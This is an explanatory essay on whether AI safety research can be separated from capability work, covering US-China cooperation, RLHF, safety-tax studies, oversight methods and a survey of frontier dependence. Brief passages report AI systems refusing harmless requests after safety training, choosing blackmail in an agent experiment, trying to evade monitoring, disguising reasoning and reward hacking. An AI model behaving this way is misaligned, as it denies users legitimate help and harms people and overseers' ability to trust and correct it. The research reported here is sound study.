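# Can AI Safety and Security Work Be Separated from Capability Development?

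## What it means to separate safety from capability

AI safety research is meant to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems cause by accident, through misuse, or by pursuing goals nobody intended. Much more work goes into making those systems more capable, and often the same companies do both. Governments and AI developers increasingly propose cooperating with rivals on safety and security while competing with them on capability. This works only if people can tell the two kinds of work apart, and can do or share one without the other.

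### Sharing safety, competing on capability

The US government now takes this position towards China. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents, while continuing to compete for AI supremacy. The warning channel was not yet working six days later, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Some developers take a similar position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while holding firm on export controls, which keep China from getting the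 most advanced chips. Daniel Castro argues in a summary from ITIF (2025), a US technology think tank, that even without common laws the two countries can run joint research, report incidents and test systems by trying to make them fail, much as Washington and Moscow worked together on nuclear safety.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and Grace Werner, an independent researcher, also want cooperation. But in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), they reject the idea that states should compete on every capability and share all safety and security work, because in practice these areas are "deeply intertwined". They add that nuclear technology was intertwined in the same way, and that a balance is possible for AI too.

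Brundage and Werner start from the premise that AI serves almost any purpose, civilian or military, and that one event can shift the competition and spread benefits at the same time. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry but also said Americans would gain from DeepSeek's efficiencies. Their precedent for managing this mixture is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed for nuclear dominance and reactor sales but also signed arms control agreements, backed a non-proliferation regime and set up hotlines. Brundage and Werner also hold that China will build very powerful AI whatever Washington does, since export controls only postpone it. If they are right, a secret leaked during cooperation would shorten the American lead by some months, whereas it might end an American monopoly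 if China could be stopped from building such AI.

Nuclear hotlines and arms control treaties show that rivals can warn and restrain each other while they compete. This is a weaker claim than that rivals can share safety methods while withholding the rest of their technology. A hotline does not require either side to hand over a safety technology, and a treaty limits what states build without teaching them how to build it safely. A closer precedent is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes it as technology that Washington shared even with the Soviet Union. Participants at a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) wrote up often compared AI to nuclear weapons, but stressed that the two fundamentally differ and need different frameworks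 for managing risk.

### The basic terms

Capability is what an AI system can do across tasks, whether or not anyone wants it done. A chatbot that can write a convincing letter from a bank has that capability whether the bank or a fraudster asks for the letter. Safety research aims to reduce harm, for example by studying why a medical chatbot invents drug doses and how to make it admit that it does not know. Security work protects AI systems from theft, tampering and attack, or uses AI to protect other systems, as when a shop uses a model to find security flaws in its own website before attackers do. Alignment means making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A household assistant told to cut the electricity bill is badly aligned if it switches off the freezer.

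Alignment and safety are different, though people often use the words as synonyms. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) defines a system as aligned when it aims at what its developer intends, and as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. An aligned system can still fail through incompetence. Alignment can also make a system more dangerous if its developer intends something dangerous. So a state that gives a rival a better alignment method helps the rival get what it wants from its AI, whatever that is.

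Much of the entanglement between safety and capability comes from how developers build large models. A model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. In pre-training, developers feed the network huge amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may show it examples of good answers, or reward some outputs and penalise others. Anyone who copies the finished weights has in effect copied the model, which is why much security work aims to keep the weights secret.

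Safety and capability work overlap in post-training, which developers use both to make a model refuse dangerous requests and to make it better at mathematics and programming. One common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people prefer. Another rewards answers that a computer can check, such as a correct proof or a program that runs. The two techniques otherwise work in much the same way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger initial training runs.

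Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks measure capability, for example with graduate-level science questions, and others measure safety, for example by testing whether a model gives biased answers. Scores are an imperfect guide to how models perform in real use, because models often do better on tests.

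A single project can be both safety and capability research, because capability is defined by what a system can do and safety research by what the researcher is trying to achieve. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), which drew on a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, limits its subject to research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The word "merely" leaves room for research that does both. When safety research raises general capability, intentionally or not, the gain is called a capability externality.

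### Two questions that people run together

Separating safety from capability raises two questions, and in arguments about cooperation people tend to slip from one to the other. The first is whether work on safety advances capability. This is a question about cause and effect in research, and it would have an answer even if there were only one AI developer. The second is whether rivals can share safety work while withholding capability. It concerns their relative position, so it arises only when there are at least two developers.

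Whether safety work advances capability and whether it is safe to share with a rival are different questions. A published training method might make models both more honest and better at mathematics, yet a government could discuss it with a rival that has already read the paper without revealing anything new. A developer's private list of prompts that get past its model's safeguards makes no model more capable, but a rival could use the list to attack that model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) treats advancing capabilities as one risk of cooperation, alongside exposing sensitive information and giving a partner opportunities to do harm. Either of the last two risks could rule out a joint project that had no effect on capability.

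Some safety work may meet both conditions. Song and colleagues suggest that certain risk evaluations, risk-management standards and verification mechanisms could offer "minimal competitive edge" while serving everyone, and compare such advances with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The comparison favors their case, though, because the two aircraft makers sell into the same markets under the same safety regulators, and no comparable authority oversees the United States and China.

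The governments' own concerns are mostly about relative position. The Straits Times reported that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September 2026, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Chinese side fears containment. According to *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another attempt to hold back China's technology. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, raised a different objection in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), saying that the United States could not check whether China kept any commitment it made. This verification problem would remain even if safety and capability research had nothing in common.

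Some cooperation avoids the problem of separation because the two sides only make promises about their conduct and share no research. In November 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), and in the same week Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips. Separation is harder when one side would have to show the other how something works.

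### Four senses of separation

Even when the two questions are treated separately, "separable" may refer to the results of safety work, its inputs, the information it exposes or the people who do it.

Safety work is separable in its results if it makes a model safer without making it more capable. An external filter that blocks questions to a chatbot about biological weapons clearly meets this standard, since it doesn't change what the model can do. Training on human feedback is harder to classify because raters reward useful answers as well as harmless ones. Capability gains can also affect safety. The textbook summary *Safety and General Capabilities* points out that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers, and may also be better at deceiving people. A rising safety score may therefore reflect only an increase in capability. *Safetywashing* (2024)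 addresses this problem by checking how closely safety benchmarks track general capability.

Separability in inputs depends on what the research needs before it can start. If researchers can study a danger only in frontier models, the most capable at the time, then somebody must build them first. Amodei holds a strong form of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing AI down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria", because the models of that time could not deceive or act coherently in the world. He considers today's models a gold mine. This view suits his company, which builds frontier models, although he offers it in an essay that argues for slowing down.

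A team that explains to a rival how it tests for a dangerous ability may also reveal what its own model can do, and which prompts or tools draw the ability out. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials value safety talks partly for the insight they give into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can presumably value them for similar insight into Washington's. In security work, the tool itself may be the sensitive part, since software that finds flaws for a defender to repair will also find them for an attacker.

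Organisational separability is the most practical of the four kinds. It means that people who do not develop capabilities can do the safety work, in a university, a government institute or an independent testing body. If they can, a state could fund safety without funding capability, and a company's critics would not need to work for the company.

The same piece of work can be separable in one of these senses but not in another. Amodei's September essay proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training process. He compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. This work is cleanly separate in organisation, because the evaluators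 belong to another body and build nothing. It is fairly separate in results, though a company that learns where its model cheats can use the finding to build a better product. It is not separate in inputs, because the evaluators need the company's models and access to its training process. That access also exposes the information a company guards most closely. An American developer can manage the exposure with contracts and some trust when the evaluator is also American, but it is very unlikely to give a Chinese state laboratory the same access. Song and colleagues treat this difficulty as a research problem, and their priorities include secure infrastructure that would let outsiders test a model thoroughly without being able to steal it.

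### Differential development

Differential technological development, a strategy the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, depends on at least partial separation. It aims to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The reasoning is that if a dangerous technology is coming anyway, it helps to have the protection first. For example, a vaccine is far more useful if it exists before a virus escapes than if it arrives a year later.

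The strategy can work even if safety and capability partly overlap. Suppose a project brings reliable methods of controlling advanced AI forward by *s* months, and brings the AI that needs controlling forward by *c* months. By this measure, the project helps if *s* is greater than *c*. If *s* is 12 and *c* is 3, the world gains nine months of preparation, but if *c* is 15, it loses three. The choice between projects would be irrelevant only if *s* equalled *c* for every project. In practice, nobody can predict either number with much confidence. AI also poses several risks at once, which a single subtraction cannot capture. Better human feedback may make a model less likely to pursue the wrong goal, but it may also make the model easier to sell, which would bring misuse closer.

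Amodei wants developers to pace the frontier by slowing the growth of capabilities, so that risk prevention has time to catch up. He believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Safety research that needs strong models, as in the remark about bacteria, could continue during a slowdown if existing models are strong enough to learn from, and Amodei thinks they now are. Pacing therefore requires less separation than it appears to, because safety research can depend on past capability work as long as it can proceed for a while without more.

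Rivalry can change whether a safety method seems worth publishing. Anthropic's founding strategy assumed that other companies could adopt safety methods once somebody published them, and by Bostrom's standard a method with *s* at 12 and *c* at 3 looks well worth publishing. But a government that measures its safety by its lead over a competitor will notice the three months of capability gain first. If its own laboratories already use the method, publication gives that whole gain to the competitor. The same paper may therefore shorten the government's lead even as it leaves the world better prepared.

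## Safety methods that also make models more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method that also made AI more capable. Researchers who worried about alignment did much of the early work on it, and it later helped turn language models into products. Research on supervising AI systems and understanding what happens inside them may have similar effects, though there is less evidence for this. Safety work can also speed up AI development without making a model more capable, if it makes the model easier to sell.

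### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Pre-training teaches a language model to continue a text, not to do what a user asks. A pre-trained model given the question "How do I boil an egg?" may continue with more cooking questions, since web pages often list questions together. RLHF pushes the model towards answers that people prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

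First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts.

The second step turned human preferences into a score. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a number meant to predict how much people will like it. If answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the choices the contractors made.

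In the third step, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and training adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model only approximates human taste, so too much of this training produces answers that score well but people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model drifted from its state after the first step.

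They then asked contractors to compare answers to prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. The contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, although it was no less biased.

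The small model can't have known more than one over a hundred times its size. RLHF worked here largely as elicitation, drawing out abilities the model already had from pre-training. A good prompt could have some of the same effect. When the researchers gave the large GPT-3 a prompt with examples of instructions being followed, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%. Still, a model that reliably does what people ask can do more for them than one that needs careful prompting, which is a gain in capability as defined here.

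The contractors' instructions help explain why safety and usefulness rose together. When the two conflicted during training, as when a user asked for something potentially harmful, contractors were to put helpfulness to the user first. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A developer who paid raters only to mark dangerous answers would probably get a smaller capability gain from the same three steps.

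### What safety training costs

InstructGPT also got worse at some tasks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, which Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing some ordinary pre-training into the third step, and contractors liked the resulting model just as much. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), a later study by Lin and colleagues also found that RLHF made models somewhat worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

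The alignment tax is a model's capability score before safety training minus its score afterwards. A negative tax means the model gained ability, so a tax of −2 points is a capability externality of 2 points.

Most of the recent measurements concern reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied one such model, s1.1-32B. Reasoning training had raised its average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests from 40.76% to 63.40%, but also the share of harmful questions that it answered harmfully, from 16.7% to 60.4%. The researchers then trained the model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with brief refusals. Harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.49%. This safety tax of 30.91 points was larger than the 22.64-point gain from reasoning training.

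Another dataset, SafeChain, trains the model to reason at length before it refuses. It lowered the model's score by only 7.09 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, at least when developers train for reasoning first and safety second.

Later experiments suggest that much of the tax came from the specific training method. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety examples written by other models or by people pull a model away from its own way of reasoning. When they repeated the brief-refusal training on a smaller model, s1.1-7B, its average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rewrote the same examples in its own words, accuracy fell only to 48.7%. The average safety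 score was 96.3% with the rewritten examples and 99.5% with the originals.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, limited how much safety training could change the model. They froze the original weights and added to each chosen weight matrix a correction that can be written as one column of numbers multiplied by one row. Ordinary training changes the weights in many more independent directions, most of which are unnecessary for refusing harmful requests. The restricted training made models about as safe as ordinary training did and kept their reasoning close to its earlier level, and the reasoning of a 7-billion-weight model improved. The method did not work on models trained to follow instructions but not to reason, and the researchers did not test it against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

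Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report a negative tax. At each training step, they calculate which change to the weights would improve safety and which would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the average safety score rose from 30.98 to 82.66, and the average over five capability tests rose from 45.94 to 47.39. The tax was 45.94 − 47.39 = −1.45 points. (Sun and colleagues' own formula counts any gain as a tax of zero, so it cannot register a negative one.)

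| Study | Model | Safety training | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Brief refusals | 63.40 | 32.49 | 30.91 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Refusals with long reasoning | 63.40 | 56.31 | 7.09 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Brief refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 | 39.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Brief refusals in the model's own words | 57.8 | 48.7 | 9.1 |
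| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | SAVeR² | 45.94 | 47.39 | −1.45 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | SAVeR² | 65.50 | 64.82 | 0.68 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | SAVeR² | 73.35 | 73.84 | −0.49 |

The three studies averaged different tests, so the taxes can be compared only within a study. The negative taxes are also weaker evidence of a capability externality than they seem. Nearly all of the 1.5-billion-weight model's gain came from a set of short programming problems and a competition mathematics test, on which it solved one more question out of 30. SAVeR² also includes mathematics, programming and general questions in its training, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary capability training rather than safety training. When Sun and colleagues left that material out for the 7-billion-weight model, its mathematics and programming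 scores dropped by about three points each.

A model can also get worse in ways that users would notice but a capability average doesn't show. After the training, the 7-billion-weight model's average fell by less than a point, but its refusal rate for harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones rose from 5% to 48%. Additional training against needless refusals reduced that rate to 22%.

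The tax therefore depends heavily on the method, and the best recent methods bring it close to zero. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to pre-training data had a marginal effect on general capabilities, and points out that a low tax makes developers more likely to use a method. A tax near zero also suits rivals deciding what to share. A method with a large positive tax gives a rival no extra capability, but the rival has little reason to adopt it. If the tax were large and negative, the method would spread quickly, but the developer sharing it would also be improving its rivals' performance.

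### Better feedback on work that people cannot check

RLHF is limited by how well its raters can judge answers. If they can't tell that a proof is wrong, the reward model will learn to favour convincing mistakes. Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge unaided. It can directly improve capability, because more accurate judgements of difficult answers are also a better signal for training models to produce them.

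An early example from OpenAI, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), compared two ways of training a reward model on mathematics. Outcome supervision marks only a solution's final result, while process supervision marks every step. Process supervision appealed to the researchers partly for safety reasons, since it rewards a model for reasoning in ways that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision can reward a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. Labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers then had each reward model pick the best of many solutions to the same problem.

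The process-supervised reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model. The two models were trained on different data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax. This is a loose use of the term, because they compared two kinds of supervision rather than one model before and after safety training. The capability gain is still well demonstrated for choosing among solutions, but they did not go on to train the model that wrote the solutions.

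A year later, a scalable oversight team at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The team paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, then used RLHF to reward critiques that found them. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, though it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist.

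McAleese and colleagues estimated, by what they called naive extrapolation, that matching CriticGPT's bug-finding through scale alone would take about 30 times as much pre-training compute. That is a very large gain from a safety project, though only on one task and on bugs like those it was trained on. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. Correcting such data should improve the next model, but this is still a conjecture because the experiments tested the critiques, not a model trained with their help.

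*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) comes closer to showing that step. The researchers had a weak model comment on a stronger model's answers, kept the most useful comments, and trained the stronger model to answer without them as it did with them. The stronger model improved at following precise instructions and answering graduate-level science questions, both standard measures of capability.

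Results for debate, another oversight method, are less consistent. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they followed a debate. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier tests of four oversight games, in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

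Debate may add little to capability where computers can already check the answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a model on mathematics with another AI as judge. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly. But the model's accuracy levelled off lower than when it trained on automatically checked answers, so a developer who only wants a model to be better at mathematics would use the automatic checks.

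The largest capability gain would come in work with no answer key, such as judging a research plan or a business strategy. Good oversight of such work would help developers train models on almost any professional task. But the evidence is also weakest here. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls it unclear whether debate and similar proposals work on research tasks of this kind.

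### Understanding what happens inside a model

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Safety researchers hope to use it to catch a model that gives acceptable answers for bad reasons. Engineers could use the same knowledge to find out why a model fails and design a better one.

The usual example is H3, a design for language models published in December 2022. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on an AI safety forum, interpretability work inspired H3, which can handle longer texts than the transformer, the design behind most language models. A commenter on the post accepts that researchers have credited interpretability with several advances, but argues that none is known to have been used in the best models. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping once the networks get bigger.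 A commenter on another forum post, *A rocket interpretability analogy*, doubts that interpretability has led to any major capability advance that would not have happened without it.

This is reasonable evidence that interpretability did little for capability in its early years, but weaker evidence about the future. According to the reply on H3 itself, so few advances last that we can learn little from each case, and a single one that did last could matter a great deal.

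More recent work uses interpretability during training. In *Features as Rewards*, the interpretability company Goodfire used probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity, to detect when the model was likely to be making something up. It then used the probes' readings as rewards in reinforcement learning. Goodfire reports that the model made things up less and got no worse in other respects. The probes still worked as monitors after training, and developers could also use them to choose better answers by using more computation when the model was running.

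A model that invents fewer facts is both safer and more useful, so this overlap between safety and capability is demonstrated, though narrow. Goodfire's essay *Intentional design* has a much broader aim. It proposes working out what a model would learn from each piece of training data and intervening to change what it learns. If this works, a developer could use it to teach honesty or to teach programming more efficiently. This is still a research goal, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it.

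### Safer models that sell better

Safety training can also advance capabilities by making models easier to sell, an effect that benchmark scores don't measure. A hospital will not buy a dictation system that invents drug doses, however well it does on science exams. If safety training fixes the problem, the developer gains a customer and can spend the revenue on chips and researchers for the next model. This can happen even when the alignment tax is positive. InstructGPT was worse than GPT-3 at translation, but people still preferred it.

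An overview for AI researchers, *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, recommends alignment work to people interested in capability, partly because such work can enable product launches. It names RLHF as the most prominent case of alignment work that improved capabilities. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, the fastest growth they could recall for a consumer internet service. A wave of investment followed. It is hard to say how much of this growth and investment RLHF caused, and people in AI safety have argued about it since.

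### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Dario Amodei, his manager at the start, persuaded him to use real human feedback instead of simulated feedback. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends the work but rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

He defends it by arguing that researchers cannot get far with difficult alignment problems until somebody has built the simple solution and seen where it fails. Debate and other oversight methods need the same techniques for learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on such judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong with it.

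He argued that RLHF was not very important commercially, since developers could get nearly as far by training models to imitate good answers, and that others would have developed it before long anyway. He also thought that holding back useful methods could backfire, because people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would be more abrupt when they caught up. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

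Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that this was hard to reconcile with ChatGPT, since in his view RLHF was roughly the only thing that separated it from GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT's success had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI capabilities by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same, because Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI, was the only other capability-focused laboratory that had set up its own RLHF system in the year and a half before ChatGPT.

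Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and could hold a conversation, at a time when few people realised how good language models had become. He thought it would have done about as well if OpenAI had instead trained it to imitate good dialogues. He also thought that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him.

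Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than about the causes. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano found that plausible and guessed that the increase might bring very advanced AI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed very advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka considered the $10 billion three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more.

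No clean experiment isolates how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's popularity. The nearest comparison is between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained by imitation and the next with RLHF. Christiano saw real but modest differences between them, though other commenters noted that OpenAI might have changed the pre-training data too. Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was so erratic that he called it commercially unviable, as a sign of what companies would have had to sell without RLHF. But he relied on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

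The exchange also predates reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. If experience with RLHF sped up their development, estimates based on ChatGPT alone are too low. But reinforcement learning is much older than RLHF, and capability researchers had good reason to try it on language models anyway.

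Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF achieved nothing for safety if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capability if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it was going to happen, and that harm has to be weighed against benefits. Differential development calls for this comparison. Christiano and Habryka estimated how much RLHF sped up capability development, mostly in days or weeks, but neither estimated how much sooner it made it possible to control advanced AI.

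## How far safety research needs capable models

Safety research may also depend on capability research. Researchers need models to study, and two leading AI developers have argued that the most important safety work requires the most capable ones. If the developers are right, safety research can't get far ahead of capability research, and a country or university without access to frontier models can contribute little.

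### The case for frontier access

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) presents the need to study frontier models as a major reason the company exists, and gives four arguments for it. The most serious dangers may arise only in systems with near-human ability, so they may be very hard to study earlier. Some safety methods work only on large models; examples are debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow, because the models that worry them most don't exist yet. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models could show this convincingly.

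Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar view that year in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He called it "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capability separately, and wrote that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But he also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise, which makes sense only if people can tell the two apart well enough to compare them.

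Both companies have commercial reasons to build frontier models, whether or not safety research needs them. Anthropic acknowledged that its research might speed up a dangerous technology, but said that staying far behind the frontier would slow down vital safety work. Matuschak, in a set of published notes titled *Anthropic*, found this unpersuasive because the company did not discuss the incentives its founders, funders and employees would have to accelerate. The aims of building frontier models and doing safety research can also merge closely. *The Checklist*, a later plan written from Anthropic's point of view, treats a shortage of computing power or a botched pre-training run as a threat to the company's safety work.

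A researcher who needs today's best model can use it without anyone training a better one, so Anthropic's argument supports pushing the frontier forward only where the danger, or the behaviour of a safety method, can't be seen in existing models. Some of the dangers it had in mind have since appeared in more capable models, which give researchers more to study but also make the problem harder. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned in September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes tries to evade human monitoring and is more likely to disguise its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, added that progress in intelligence "does not guarantee progress in alignment".

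### Is it worth hurrying?

A 2022 forum post, *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position*, makes a more general case for capability research. Its author argues that nobody can align advanced AI without understanding how it works, and that delaying capability research could lead to a sudden burst of progress later, leaving little time to learn from it. One commenter replied that speeding up AI by some number of years amounts to losing that many years of every safety researcher's work, unless it also makes development more gradual.

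Another commenter used made-up numbers to show that the case for hurrying depends on how much useful safety research people can do before the most relevant models exist. Suppose safety researchers could have either ten years, with the right kind of AI available only for the last two, or six years with it available throughout. If a year of safety research is worth *v* with the right kind of AI and *u* without it, the ten years are worth 8*u* + 2*v* and the six years are worth 6*v*. The six years are better only if *u* is less than half of *v*.

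### What 521 pieces of research needed

A study posted on an AI safety forum in 2026 examined 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, collected using three annual reviews of the field. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored all but 44 of them from 1 to 4 by how much their main result depended on frontier capability. The 44 had too little evidence to judge.

Work scored 1 if its result did not depend on experiments with AI models, as with a set of mathematical definitions of reward hacking. It scored 2 if its experiments succeeded on smaller, older or otherwise ordinary models. It scored 3 if stronger models improved it but the central finding also held below the frontier. For example, one experiment tested whether models acting as agents inside a company would resort to blackmail. It included some of the best models of the time, but DeepSeek-R1, which the study did not count as a frontier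 model, chose blackmail in 79% of the main trials. Work scored 4 if its result needed a frontier model, as when OpenAI taught its reasoning model o1 to reason about safety rules before answering. Work that used a frontier model without needing one scored lower.

| Research | Needed no frontier model (1–2) | Stronger models helped (3) | Needed a frontier model (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 477 scored contributions | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
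| The 96 most cited for their age | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Contributions involving frontier developers | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |

Only 13 of the 477 contributions needed a frontier model, as did only seven of the 96 most cited. Stronger models often helped, though, and they helped more with the most cited work.

The need for capable models varied widely between subfields. All 43 theoretical papers scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 interpretability papers. Work on evaluations and benchmarks was more dependent on capable models, with 62.5% scoring 3. Control and monitoring had the largest share of frontier-dependent work, at 8.9%. This subfield studies how to supervise a model that may be trying to evade its supervisors, and researchers can't test such supervision properly on a model too weak to get around it.

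These results are strong evidence against the claim that safety research generally needs frontier models, but they have limits. The author hand-labelled only ten papers, and the model's scores matched the author's on five. On the other five, they disagreed over whether the paper deserved a 2 or a 3, so the share of work that stronger models assisted is uncertain. The author also rescored a sample of 100 papers using instructions that favoured each side of the argument in turn, and the frontier-dependent share stayed between 0% and 5%. However, none of the hand-labelled papers scored 4, so nobody has checked how well the model identifies frontier-dependent work.

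Counts of published papers leave out unpublished research inside AI companies, where work that depends on frontier models is most likely to be. Published research also reflects which models researchers could access. A university team that can't examine the inside of a frontier model will choose a question it can answer with a smaller one, and its paper will count as evidence that smaller models are enough. Counting papers also gives each the same weight, although one result about how the strongest models deceive people could matter more than 20 about weaker models.

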